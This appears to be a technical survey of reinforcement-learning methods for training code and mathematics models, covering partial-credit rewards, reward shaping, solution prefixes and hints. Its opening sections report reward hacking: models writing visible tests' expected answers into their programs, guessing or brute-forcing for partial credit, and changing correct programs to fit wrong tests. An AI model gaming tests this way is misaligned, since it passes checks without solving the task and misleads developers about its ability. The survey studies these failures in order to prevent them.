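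Putting several cases in one test makes it much harder to pass by guessing. If a test contains ten independent YES or NO questions with equally likely answers, a fixed list of guesses has about a one in a thousand chance of passing.

Tests that the model can see are easier still, because it can copy their answers. *Agnostics* also tried rewarding programs for passing the public tests alone, and models wrote the expected answers directly into their programs. A pass-rate reward that includes public tests also gives credit for copied answers, but less. *RefineRL* mixes public and private tests in its reward. If three of 20 tests are public and come first, a program that copies their answers gets 0.15 under the linear version and 0.0225 under the squared one.

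Squaring makes copying a poor choice for a model that can do better. But if every other program in the group fails the first test, a reward of only 0.0225 is still the highest, and dividing by the standard deviation turns it into a large advantage.

Chen and colleagues instead leave the tests they show the model out of the reward. They rank each problem's tests by how often a smaller model passes them, use the four easiest for feedback, and compute the reward from the rest. This removes the incentive to copy visible answers and takes four easy tests out of the pass rate, but it leaves fewer tests for scoring.

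Even so, their models learned to rely too heavily on the visible tests. To measure this, the researchers inserted tests with wrong expected answers into the feedback and checked whether the model changed correct programs to satisfy them. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only to write single programs fell from 43.4% correct to 41.0% after one revision. After training with *COBALT*, it started higher, at 47.0%, but fell further, to 41.5%. Some revised programs had the wrong answer written into them. When the training data also included wrong tests, the score rose from 47.7% to 50.6% after one revision, so the model could learn to rely less on the feedback.

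### Can a bonus leave the goal unchanged?

Bonuses that distract from a goal were a problem before language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, explains their result with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. Going one step forward and one step back then earns −1 + 3 − 1 = +1, so the bicycle can collect reward forever by repeating these two moves.

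This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, whom Klassen quotes. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal but did not penalize it for driving away, so it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe a version closer to the brute-force problem. If a bicycle gets a bonus for staying balanced, and turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best choice may be to keep circling.

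The solution is to charge for moving away as much as the bonus pays for moving closer. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ = 1, the bicycle gains 3 for a step forward and loses 3 for a step back, so a circle earns no bonus.

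Over a whole attempt the intermediate potentials cancel, and the bonuses add up to

Φ(end) − Φ(start)

The theorem requires the end state to have a potential of zero when γ = 1. The total bonus is then −Φ(start), which is the same for every attempt from the same starting point. Adding the same amount to every attempt cannot change which behaviour is best and, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out, it also preserves the order of all the others. Ng and colleagues showed that this form is necessary as well as sufficient. Any other bonus of this kind changes the best behaviour in some tasks.

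The pass rate does not meet this condition, because a model that writes one program per problem finishes in a single attempt, and the pass rate then gives different programs different rewards. This may leave the best possible behaviour unchanged, since nothing beats always passing every test. But it changes the ranking of everything below that, which is why brute force ranks above an algorithm that works one time in ten.

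When the model writes a single program per rollout, a bonus that met the condition would be safe only because it gave no signal. It would add the same amount to every rollout's reward, and GRPO would remove that amount when it subtracted the group's mean.

When the model can revise its program, a developer could give a bonus based on the change in the pass rate from one turn to the next. The effect depends on how the developer handles drops in the pass rate and the end of the rollout. The table gives the total bonus for three rollouts that start from a pass rate of zero.

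| Pass rates of successive programs | Every rise and fall counts | Only rises count | Every change counts, and the final pass rate is deducted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.05, 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.15 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.05, 1 | 1 | 1.55 | 0 |

If every change in the pass rate counts, the total reward equals the final pass rate and has all the same drawbacks. If only rises count, the model can earn more by breaking its program and repairing it than by solving the problem straight away, like the bicycle riding in circles. Only the last version satisfies the theorem, and it gives every rollout the same total reward.

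Such a bonus can still speed up learning in methods that estimate the future reward from each state, because it arrives before the rollout ends. Müller and Kudenko show that how much it helps depends on the initial estimates and on the task's own rewards. Ordinary GRPO gains nothing from the bonus, because it makes no such estimates and gives a whole rollout one advantage. A trainer could create a signal by crediting each turn only with its own change in the pass rate, but the model would then be maximizing immediate improvement, and the theorem's guarantee would no longer hold.

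Chen and colleagues include a bonus of this sort:

0.1 × (pass rate of the new program − best pass rate so far)

*COBALT* compares each new program with the best earlier one, so the model gains nothing by breaking a program and restoring it. But *COBALT* trains on one turn at a time, and all 16 programs in a group continue from the same earlier turns. The best earlier pass rate is therefore the same for all of them, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Apart from a cap on the total reward, this leaves a tenth of the new program's pass rate, which is ordinary partial credit with a small weight.

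### Safeguards and the curves to watch

No bonus can both keep the order unchanged and give GRPO a signal, so a developer who uses partial credit has to limit the harm it does. The average reward is a poor measure of whether this is working. In the *Agnostics* experiment, reward from wrong answers rose faster than reward from full passes, which would be visible only if the two were plotted separately. The table lists the main safeguards, with a more specific warning sign for each.

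| Safeguard | Incentive it removes | Cost | Warning sign in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small weight on the pass rate | Choosing brute force over an algorithm that already works fairly often | Weak signal from unsolved problems | Pass rate rises while the share of full passes stays flat or falls |
| All-or-nothing groups of tests | Collecting scattered passes by guessing | One small bug can cancel most of the credit | Points from easy groups reach their maximum while points from hard groups stay near zero |
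| Squaring | Stopping after the easy early tests | Scores depend on the order of the tests | More and more programs first fail at the same test |
| Full-pass reward | Settling for a partial solution when some attempts solve the problem | No effect until the first full pass | Share of groups with a full pass stops rising |
| Varied tests | Printing fixed answers or covering only one kind of input | More work to write and check tests, and slower judging | More programs print the same output for every input |

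All-or-nothing groups work well against guessing. On the YES or NO problem, a program that always prints NO earns nothing if every group includes a test whose answer is YES. These groups work less well against brute force, which still earns the easy group's full share of the points because its tests are short. Attempts at the right algorithm earn, on average, a share equal to their success rate p. So the easy group's share should be smaller than the success rate the model can reach with the right algorithm, and on a hard problem that rate is close to zero.

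*RefineRL* also provides some evidence for squaring beyond the comparison described earlier, which used training data in which the model also had to repair its own programs. With the squared reward on the plain problems alone, the model scored 66.95% and 57.96% on the two sets of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 64.22% and 55.36% for the binary reward with the additional repair data. The repair data therefore cannot fully explain the benefit, but isolating the effect of squaring would require a run with the binary reward on the plain problems.

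One way to vary the tests is to remove some of them. Suppose the 12 short tests in the example mostly check the same thing, and a developer keeps only three, including the one that the buggy program passes. Brute force then passes 3 of 11 tests instead of 12 of 20. The right algorithm now matches brute force's average score when 20% of attempts at it succeed, down from 58%, and the judge has fewer tests to run. Removing tests therefore addresses the cardinality bias described by Wang and colleagues without using weights. However, the developer might remove the only short test that catches a particular mistake, such as the test with a list of negative numbers. To reduce this risk, the developer can run a varied set of wrong programs and, for each one, keep at least one test that it fails.

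Adding a full-pass bonus to the pass rate is another way of giving the pass rate a small weight. A bonus of 5 produces the same preferences as adding a fifth of the pass rate to the binary reward. In the example, the bonus has to be more than about 4.6 for the right algorithm to earn more reward. At a success rate of one in a thousand, it would have to be about 550. If the model never writes a program that passes every test, it never receives the bonus, so no bonus is large enough.

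## Supplying the first part of a solution

Training can keep the binary reward and give the model a prefix, the opening part of a reference solution. The model continues from the prefix, and the judge runs the complete program on every test. A brute-force program that fails the long tests still gets no reward. But because the model has less left to write, it sometimes produces a program that passes every test, so the group contains a success to reinforce.

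Most of the experiments are in mathematics, where the prefix is the start of a written solution and a checker tests only the final answer. The main test on single programs dates from 2024, and recent work on software projects uses a different kind of prefix.

### Why a later start raises the success rate

Writing a program takes a series of decisions, and one wrong decision can make the whole program fail. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *StepCoder*, describe this with the conditional statements in a program, such as its "if" lines. For a program with three of them, the chance of a correct result is roughly proportional to

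P_o × P_1 × P_2 × P_3

where P_1, P_2 and P_3 are the chances of getting each conditional statement right and P_o is the chance for all the other code. Suppose each of the three has a 10% chance and the other code is always right. A prefix that already contains some of the conditional statements removes their factors from the product:

| Conditional statements in the prefix | Chance of a full pass | Chance of a mixed group of 16 |
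|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 1% | 15% |
| 2 | 10% | 81% |

Real solutions are less regular. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured success on five mathematics problems with prefixes of increasing length. Success stayed near zero until the prefix included a key step, such as the lemma that the solution depends on, and then jumped. A prefix that stops just short of the key step may therefore be no better than none. The rise is smoother when averaged over many problems. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) made a similar measurement on hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Success rose from 9.1% with no prefix to 79.0% with the whole solution in the prompt, so the model still got about a fifth of its answers wrong.

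In theory, supplying the first part of a solution can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs. Suppose writing a program requires 20 decisions, each between one right and one wrong option. A model that guesses will succeed about once in a million attempts. If a prefix supplies the first 19 decisions, the model succeeds half the time and soon learns the last one. With 18 supplied, it again has only one new decision to learn. Working backwards like this takes about 40 attempts in all, if one success is enough to learn each decision. Setlur and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a worst case, in which the number of attempts needed in ordinary training grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

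Training with prefixes usually involves these steps:

1. Sample unaided attempts to find the problems that need help.
2. Cut a reference solution at some point and give the model the part before the cut.
3. Let the model write the rest, and score the result as usual.
4. Leave the given text out of the update.
5. Train on unaided attempts as well, or shorten the prefix as the model improves.

### Moving the start back through a program

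Dou and colleagues applied the backwards idea to code. They give the model a programming problem and most of a reference program, cut off at the start of a conditional statement. When the share of correct completions for that problem passes a threshold, they move the cut to an earlier conditional statement. By the end of training, the model has to write the whole program.

Stopping at every conditional statement would be slow for long programs, so the method uses about √E stages for a program with E conditional statements. For example, a program with nine conditional statements has three stages, and the cut moves back by three conditional statements each time.

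The reward has the same four levels as in *CodeRL*, from −1 for code that does not compile to +1 for a full pass. The judge scores the given code and the completion together, but only the completion counts in the update. The method also ignores any code that the tests never run. In one example from the paper, a test input runs only 75% of a program, so the other 25% cannot have affected that result.

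The experiments used PPO to train DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. The problems came from APPS+, a set of 7,456 problems that Dou and colleagues had cleaned by running the tests and checking each problem by hand. The table shows pass@1 on APPS+ by difficulty.

| Training method | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 53.7 | 20.1 | 5.0 | 31.7 |
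| Ignoring unexecuted code only | 58.7 | 21.7 | 7.1 | 34.6 |
| Prefixes only | 58.4 | 23.3 | 8.6 | 35.5 |
| Both | 59.7 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 36.1 |

Removing the prefixes from the full method lowers the overall score from 36.1% to 34.6%, a drop of 1.5 points. Adding them to ordinary PPO raises it by 3.8 points, so the prefixes and the method's other technique seem to overlap in what they improve. On the competition problems, where prefixes should matter most, the full method scores 8.6% and the version without them scores 7.1%. All the competition scores are close to multiples of 1/140, which suggests that the test set has about 140 problems and that the two versions differ by two of them.

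This model wrote its program directly, whereas current models usually reason at length first. They can reason about the prefix before writing any code if it is in the prompt, but not if it forms the start of their answer, as in *StepCoder*.

### The shortest prefix that works

Qu and colleagues put the prefix in the prompt. Their method, POPE, uses human-written solutions to the hard mathematics problems described earlier, which the model failed 128 times in a row. For each problem, they try prefixes of a few evenly spaced lengths and keep the shortest one that lets the starting model succeed at least once. If none works, they use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. The prompt tells the model to study the partial solution, identify the steps it contains and continue from there.

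Qu and colleagues keep each problem's prefix fixed throughout training instead of shortening it, and they train on equal numbers of prompts with and without the prefix. The prompts without it give no training signal at first, but once the model begins to solve some of them, they train it to solve problems unaided.

The table compares training with and without the aided prompts. All scores are percentages, and the model had no prefix in any of these tests.

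| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.55 | 32.89 | 49.58 | 31.04 |
| The same, with prefixes | 15.50 | 42.53 | 53.12 | 37.81 |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.22 | 23.81 | 57.19 | 37.19 |
| The same, with prefixes | 14.32 | 38.93 | 58.75 | 38.12 |
| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.24 | 25.12 | 61.88 | 37.03 |
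| The same, with prefixes | 13.98 | 36.42 | 62.01 | 40.45 |

On the hard problems alone, prefixes raised pass@1 by only two points but pass@16 by almost ten, so the model solved noticeably more problems at least once. The largest gain came when the mix included 1,000 easy problems, where ordinary training had made little progress on the hard ones. Part of that gain could come from extra practice, because the aided versions double the number of hard prompts. If the trainer draws all prompts equally often, the hard prompts' share of the mix rises from 20% to 34%. The gains on AIME and HMMT were mostly smaller.

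The wording of the prompt also affected the results. In one experiment, when Qu and colleagues told the model to continue the given solution without repeating or paraphrasing any of it, the model solved more problems with the prefix but fewer without it. They think restating the given steps helps the model connect them to what it would write on its own, which is a reason not to forbid restating just to save tokens.

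### Why not train on the reference solution itself?

A correct solution can also be used for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the solution by raising the probability of each token in it. Qu and colleagues tried this with the same human solutions. Pass@1 on the hard problems was 2.00%, compared with 13.55% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and the AIME score fell from the starting model's 48.13% to 33.89%. They also tried fine-tuning on the human prefix followed by a successful completion that the model had written itself. This reached 5.14% on the hard problems and 38.12% on AIME.

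Qu and colleagues attribute the damage from fine-tuning on human solutions to a difference in style. A human solution is short and polished, while the model reasons at length, checks its work and backtracks. After many passes over the solutions, the model memorizes them and its attempts become too similar for further exploration. If fine-tuning stops early, the model does not write reliably in either style.

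Setlur and colleagues found a similar problem even when the solutions came from the model itself. They sampled a version of Llama-3.1-8B until it produced one correct solution to each hard problem, which takes about 1/p attempts on average if each attempt succeeds with probability p. Fine-tuning on these solutions raised pass@1 at first, but the model's attempts became less varied, and pass@64 fell after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

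Using prefixes of the same solutions worked better. Training reached the same reward with half the compute, including the compute used to find the solutions, and ended with more than three times the accuracy on the training problems when the model had no help. Prefixes from another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, also worked. The method could suit programming problems without a published solution, since a judge can confirm that a sampled program passes. But a developer who relies on the model's own solutions still has to wait for the model's first correct one.

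A trainer has to leave the reference text out of the update to keep it from becoming a training target. This happens automatically if the prefix is in the prompt, because the update covers only what the model writes. If the prefix is the start of the answer, the trainer has to mask it so that its tokens contribute nothing to the gradient.

### Choosing the length of a prefix

Suppose a model never solves a programming problem that has a 40-line reference solution. A developer samples eight completions from each of several prefixes and gets these results:

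| Share of the solution given | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full passes out of 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

Qu and colleagues' rule picks 40%, or 16 lines, because that is the shortest prefix with a success. A different rule is to aim for a 50% success rate, where, as Kim and colleagues showed, the update is largest. Drawing a straight line between the results for 40% and 60% gives

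0.40 + (0.50 − 0.125) × (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.625 − 0.125) = 0.55

which is 22 lines. At a success rate of one in eight, about 66% of groups of eight would be mixed, compared with 99% at one in two. The longer prefix therefore gives a signal more often, but it leaves the model 18 lines to write instead of 24.

The straight line is only an estimate. If line 20 contains the key step, the success rate may jump from 10% to 60% there, in which case no cut gives exactly 50%. The cut should also fall between complete statements, so that the model does not have to finish a partly written one.

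Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to the 50% rule in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*. A longer prefix makes success more likely, but the solution looks less like one the model would have found by itself. They therefore weigh both effects when choosing the length. Across five mathematics benchmarks, with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their method had the highest overall pass@12 of those they compared.

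### Giving help only after a failure

The right length also changes during training, because a model needs less help as it improves. *GHPO* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025), a method for mathematics, begins with eight unaided attempts at every problem. If at least one succeeds, training proceeds as usual. If all eight fail, the trainer adds the first 25% of the reference solution to the prompt. If the model still fails every attempt, the trainer raises the share to 50% and then 75%. In the example above, 25% would probably fail and 50% would probably work.

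A problem automatically loses its prefix as soon as an unaided attempt succeeds, so nobody has to decide in advance which problems are hard. However, eight failed attempts are weak evidence that the model cannot solve a problem, so some problems get a prefix they do not need.

A model can also fail for reasons other than a problem's difficulty. Early in training, the model often put its answer in the wrong format, so Liu, Gong and colleagues switched off the prefixes for the first 20 steps. Rollouts had a limit of 2,048 tokens, so some attempts may have failed because they reached the limit before finishing.

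With Qwen2.5-7B and 18,300 problems, GHPO averaged 44.2% on six benchmarks, and ordinary GRPO averaged 40.9%. Training on easier problems first gave 41.5%, and adding a fixed 50% prefix to the difficult problems raised that to 42.2%. About 60% of the problems still needed a prefix late in training.

### Holding the success rate at one half

Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, aims for a 50% success rate throughout training, again on mathematics problems. A controller works much like a thermostat: every ten steps, it compares the average success rate with the target and adjusts the share of the solution that the model receives. It estimates the next share from the last two:

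ρ_next = ρ_now + (0.5 − s_now) × (ρ_now − ρ_before) / (s_now − s_before)

Here ρ is the share given and s is the success rate, smoothed over time.

Say that a share of 60% gave a success rate of 70%, and a share of 55% then gave 64%. The formula gives

0.55 + (0.5 − 0.64) × (0.55 − 0.60) / (0.64 − 0.70) ≈ 0.43

But the controller never changes the share by more than 0.05 at once, because success rates are noisy and a large change could overshoot. The next share is therefore 0.50. If success then falls to 57%, the formula gives 0.45, which is within the limit.

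This average share would be too small for some problems and too large for others. Before training, Beliaev makes four attempts at each problem to estimate its difficulty, then raises the share by up to 0.15 for harder problems and lowers it by up to 0.15 for easier ones. With an average share of 0.50, a somewhat hard problem with a 40-line solution might get 24 lines and a somewhat easy one 16.

For the last fifth of training, a falling cap overrides the controller. In a 240-step run, the cap starts to fall at step 192, reaches half its original value at step 216 and reaches zero at the end. Success drops during this phase, but the model practices starting from the beginning.

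The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B after training with equal compute. The model had no prefix in these tests, and the first column uses 1,000 problems from the same source as the training set.

| Method | Held-out problems | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30.1 | 63.7 | 10.1 |
| Fixed prefixes, as in Setlur and colleagues | 36.2 | 65.4 | 13.7 |
| One prefix length for all problems, falling steadily to zero | 36.8 | 67.4 | 13.5 |
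| Controller | 48.2 | 70.1 | 17.2 |

Prefixes also reduced the compute needed for each attempt, since the model had less to write. With the controller, the model went through the problems about twice in the compute that ordinary GRPO needed for one pass. This reduction does not explain the whole gain, because the controller still did much better when Beliaev ran ordinary GRPO for the same number of steps. After training, the model also solved about 17% of the problems on which it had originally failed all 16 attempts.

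The compute comparison leaves out about 37,000 rollouts made before training to set the starting length and estimate difficulty. Training itself used 123,000 rollouts. The earlier ones involved no updates, so they probably took less than a tenth of the compute that training did.

Further tests, each with one training run, suggest that most of the gain came from adjusting the prefix length during training. Removing the final fading phase lowered the score on the held-out problems to 44.8%, and adding that phase to training with fixed prefixes raised the score from 35.9% to 38.7%, so fading helped by about three points in both cases. Targets between 37.5% and 62.5% gave similar scores, while a target of 12.5% gave 41.9%.

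Other experiments found no such advantage. Agrawal and colleagues compared prefixes chosen once before training with prefixes rechosen as the model improved. The fixed prefixes did slightly better at all three model sizes, for example 31.7% against 30.8% with Qwen2.5-7B. Their adaptive version did not steer the average towards 50%, which may be why it gained less. Qu and colleagues argue that models that reason at length can manage with a fixed prefix, because they often go back over the given steps and so also learn from earlier starting points. An earlier adaptive method for mathematics, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), used models that give short answers, which cannot compensate in this way for a prefix that ends at a bad point.

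### What the reward pays for

When the model is given a prefix, it earns its reward by finishing a solution, which may be much easier than finding one. For the problem of the largest sum of consecutive entries, the right algorithm goes through the list once, keeping two running sums. The table shows what the model is rewarded for when it passes every test, as the prefix gets longer.

| Given to the model | Left to write | What a full pass rewards |
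|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole program | Finding the algorithm and writing it |
| The lines that read the list | Almost everything | The same |
| Also the two running sums, with descriptive names | The loop and the output | Working out how to update the sums |
| Also the loop | The output line | Printing the right number |

The last prefix would help a model that tends to write program B, which prints the wrong number. It would not help a model that always tries brute force, because the prefix already determines the algorithm. The update excludes the given code, so success from this starting point does not directly make the model more likely to choose that algorithm itself. The average reward could approach 1 even if the model never solved the problem unaided.

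Aiming for a 50% success rate does not prevent this. If the output format is awkward, the model might fail half the time even when it only has to write the last line. Beliaev acknowledges that a model may learn less from succeeding half the time on a short remainder than on a whole problem.

Choosing a prefix length is harder for code than for mathematics in one respect. A written solution often explains its main idea early, whereas a program may start with lines that only read the input and not show the idea until the loop. A 25% prefix could therefore reveal nothing, and a 50% prefix nearly everything. Before using prefixes, a developer could check whether the model lacks the idea or the ability to implement it. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) tests for this by giving models a contest problem with and without its editorial, a written explanation of the algorithm. If a model passes with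 the editorial, it can already write the code, and practice at completing programs would mostly train a skill it has.

Agrawal and colleagues try to correct the incentive by changing the update. For each token in an aided rollout, they divide the probability the model gives the token without the prefix by the probability it gives the token with the prefix, and multiply the advantage by the result. A success that the model was unlikely to write without the prefix therefore earns less credit.

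They show that when the correction is applied to a whole solution, successes count on average p/q times as much as before, and failures (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as much, where p is the success rate without the prefix and q the rate with it. If p is 0.1% and q is 50%, a success counts only 0.2% as much as before and a failure about twice as much. On a problem the model never solves, almost all the learning would then come from failures. The actual method applies the correction one token at a time, which makes it much milder.

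The table gives the average unaided pass@1 on three mathematics benchmarks. Agrawal and colleagues implemented the other two prefix methods themselves. They trained on problems that the starting model had failed 64 times, which came to 595 problems for the largest model.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 27.8 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| Masked prefixes, as in Setlur and colleagues | 28.4 | 23.4 | 16.4 |
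| Prefixes in the prompt, as in Qu and colleagues | 30.3 | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| Corrected update | 31.7 | 25.2 | 19.4 |

The correction gave the best results at every model size. Without it, masked prefixes were slightly worse than ordinary GRPO on the two smaller models. Beliaev, by contrast, found that the smallest model gained most from prefixes, though those prefixes faded out before training ended. Agrawal and colleagues trained the smaller models only once per method, so differences of a point or less could be chance.

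### Starting from the model's own work

In software projects, the reference solution is usually a patch, a set of changes to existing files. The first half of a patch is a less natural starting point than the first half of a program, because the agent (a model that works by running commands and editing files) also has to find the right files and understand them. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) therefore turns the reference patch into written advice, such as a plan or the location of the faulty code. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes that future work start several attempts from the same point partway through an earlier attempt.

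*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the first part of failed attempts. An agent may spend hours setting up a project correctly and then make one bad edit. SPROUT saves the files and the conversation after every turn, so a new attempt can resume just before the mistake. Each group of eight attempts has two that start from the beginning and three that branch off from each of those two.

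If both original attempts fail, the same model reviews them along with the test results. It chooses where to resume and writes the first turn of each new attempt, or branch. A successful branch gets an advantage of 1 and a failed branch gets 0. The model wrote the inherited turns itself, unlike a human reference solution, so training uses all of the first successful branch from each original attempt, including the turns before the restart.

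They trained Qwen3.8-27B this way and compared it with ordinary GRPO on the same tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Training | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hours per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 37.2 | 49.4 | – |
| Ordinary GRPO | 74.5 | 33.6 | 39.3 | 3.77 |
| Branching from saved states | 84.3 | 40.7 | 64.0 | 2.28 |

Branching improved all three scores, while ordinary GRPO lowered two of them. Each step also took 40% less time because the branches did not repeat the earlier work.

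Chen and colleagues also restart from earlier work, but on contest problems. In *COBALT*, a fine-tuned model first writes up to three programs for each problem, with test feedback between them. The model in training then writes the next program, starting from one of these partial records. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on LiveCodeBench from 32.3% to 38.5% when it could revise its program over eight turns. However, the method keeps only records that contain at least one correct program, so it drops the problems that the first model never solves. Its reward also includes partial credit, so it is hard to tell how much the starting points contributed.

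Resuming from a saved state is not enough when the model is likely to repeat its mistake. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this without any training, using GPT-5.6 Luna on DeepSWE. A single attempt solved 42.5% of the tasks in their main comparison, and the full branching method solved 85.8%. Resuming from a saved state without the reviewer's opening turn solved only 49.6%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on advice about what to do next, from a reviewer with information about why the earlier attempt failed.

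## Written hints, and whether success with help carries over

A solution prefix begins at the first line, so it may include many routine lines before the step the model cannot find. A written hint can address that step directly by naming a technique, warning of a mistake or outlining a plan. The model still has to write the whole program and pass every test.

As with prefixes, the model may learn to use hints and still fail without them. Two recent methods limit this risk: SAGE gives hints only after every attempt has failed, and HiLL also measures how much each success depends on the hint. Both were developed on mathematics, and there is little evidence on code.

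### How much a hint gives away

These hints could all help with the problem of finding the largest sum of consecutive entries in a list:

| Hint | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| Comparing every start with every end is too slow for 200,000 entries. | Find a faster algorithm and write it |
| One pass through the list is enough. What do you need to remember at each entry? | Work out the two running sums and how to update them |
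| Check what your program prints when every number is negative. | Find and fix one bug |
| For each entry x, replace the current sum with the larger of x and the current sum plus x, and print the largest value it ever takes. | Translate the sentence into code |

The hint about a single pass only suggests a strategy, so a model that succeeds with it has worked out the update rule itself, as it would have to without help. The other hint gives the update rule, which is the decisive step, so rewarding a model for passing every test mostly rewards transcription. That hint is also much more likely to lead to a solution that passes every test, so a method that only looks for groups with mixed results will tend to select it.

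How much a hint helps in training depends on which part of the solution it contains. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model split each reference solution into steps and score each step by how hard it is to find and how much the rest of the solution depends on it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different kinds of hints, then tested it without hints on six mathematics benchmarks. The model averaged 62.6% after training with the highest-scoring steps as hints, 60.4% with the first quarter of the solution, 58.7% with randomly chosen steps, and 56.5% with the first half of the solution, which was barely above the starting model's 55.5%.

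### SAGE: hints from the model itself

Liao and colleagues use the model in training as its own tutor. Their method, SAGE, handles each problem as follows:

1. The model makes eight attempts without a hint. If any succeeds, training proceeds as usual.
2. If all eight fail, the same model receives the problem with its reference solution and writes a hint. The instructions ask for three levels of detail and forbid revealing the final answer.
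3. The model makes eight new attempts with the least detailed hint in the prompt. If these all fail too, it moves up a level.
4. The trainer uses the first group that contains a success. The hint stays in the prompt when the trainer computes the update.

One example asks for the number bases above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. The first hint level suggests rewriting both numerals as ordinary expressions in the base b. The second adds that a number dividing both expressions also divides any combination of them that cancels b. The third supplies the decisive step by giving the expressions, b + 7 and 9b + 7, and the subtraction to perform, 9b + 7 − 9(b + 7). The model then only has to find that b + 7 divides 56 and list the possibilities.

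Because the current model writes the hints, they change as it improves. Liao and colleagues tested whether this affects results on the 4,500 never-solved problems described earlier, where ordinary training had raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average benchmark score only from 53.3% to 54.1%. The score reached 55.4% with second-level hints that the model wrote once, before training, 56.5% with hints from GPT-5, and 58.3% with hints freshly written by the current model. Preparing ten different hints per problem in advance gave 56.3%, so variety explains only part of the advantage of fresh hints.

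However, the advantage of fresh hints took time to appear. After 200 steps, they scored about the same as GPT-5's hints at the second level of detail (56.4% against 56.5%) and as hints written in advance at the third (57.1% against 57.0%).

Moving up through the levels only when needed raised the score to 59.2%. The score fell to 56.5% when the trainer sampled attempts with the hint but computed the update as if the model had written them without the hint. Agrawal and colleagues also compute the update for the prompt without the help, but they reweight each token to correct for the mismatch between the two prompts.

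### HiLL: a second model that learns to give hints

In HiLL, the method of Xia and colleagues, a separate 4-billion-parameter model writes the hints and learns from how well they work. The following steps apply only when all eight unaided attempts at a problem fail:

1. The hint writer receives the problem, the reference solution and one of the failed attempts. It diagnoses the failure and writes a hint of one to three sentences. It does this four times.
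2. The learner makes eight attempts with each hint.
3. Each hint gets a score for producing mixed results and for how little the successes depend on it.
4. The learner trains on the group from the best hint, provided that its score is above zero.
5. The hint writer trains with GRPO, treating the four hints as a group and their scores as rewards.

To measure dependence, the trainer computes how likely the learner was to write the same attempt with and without the hint. The hint reliance of an attempt y is

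ρ(y) = log π(y | x, h) − log π(y | x)

where x is the problem and h the hint. A reliance of zero means that the hint made no difference to the attempt's probability. A reliance of 2 means that the hint made it e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

The score of a hint is

(chance of a mixed group) × exp(−r / 0.3)

Here r is the average reliance of the successful attempts, divided by their length in tokens, with negative values counted as zero. The chance of a mixed group comes from the formula given earlier, with the observed success rate in place of p. A hint that breaks the required format or reveals the answer gets −0.2.

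Suppose a hint that gives the update rule leads to four successes in eight attempts, with a reliance of 0.2 per token. It scores 0.99 × 0.51 = 0.51. A hint about strategy that leads to one success in eight, with a reliance of 0.01, scores higher, at 0.66 × 0.97 = 0.63. The first hint would score higher if its reliance were below about 0.13, so the penalty only rules out hints that change the attempts a lot.

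Small changes in wording also affect how much the learner relies on hints. SAGE puts the phrase "Here is a hint to help you" before each hint. Xia and colleagues dropped it because the learner responded with openings such as "Given the hint", which it would be unlikely to write when no hint is given.

### Results against ordinary training and earlier methods

Both methods used the same 15,000 mathematics problems, so their results are easy to compare. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks without hints. Scaf-GRPO is an earlier method that takes its hints from a stronger model, here GPT-5.2. SAGE-Light is a version of SAGE that uses less compute and chooses each hint's level based on the model's success rate on that problem in the previous pass through the data.

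| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Training time for Qwen, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 37.8 | – |
| GRPO | 21.9 | 41.1 | 1.0 |
| Scaf-GRPO | 21.5 | 41.0 | 1.5 |
| SAGE-Light | 23.0 | 41.9 | 1.2 |
| SAGE | 23.9 | 42.3 | 2.3 |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7 | 42.7 | – |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 | 2.6 |

HiLL scored about three points higher than ordinary GRPO on both Llama and Qwen, and one to two points higher than SAGE. The reliance penalty accounts for 0.9 points of HiLL's score on Llama and 1.5 on Qwen. It also made the hints shorter and less mathematical. Without the penalty, reliance on hints rose steadily during training.

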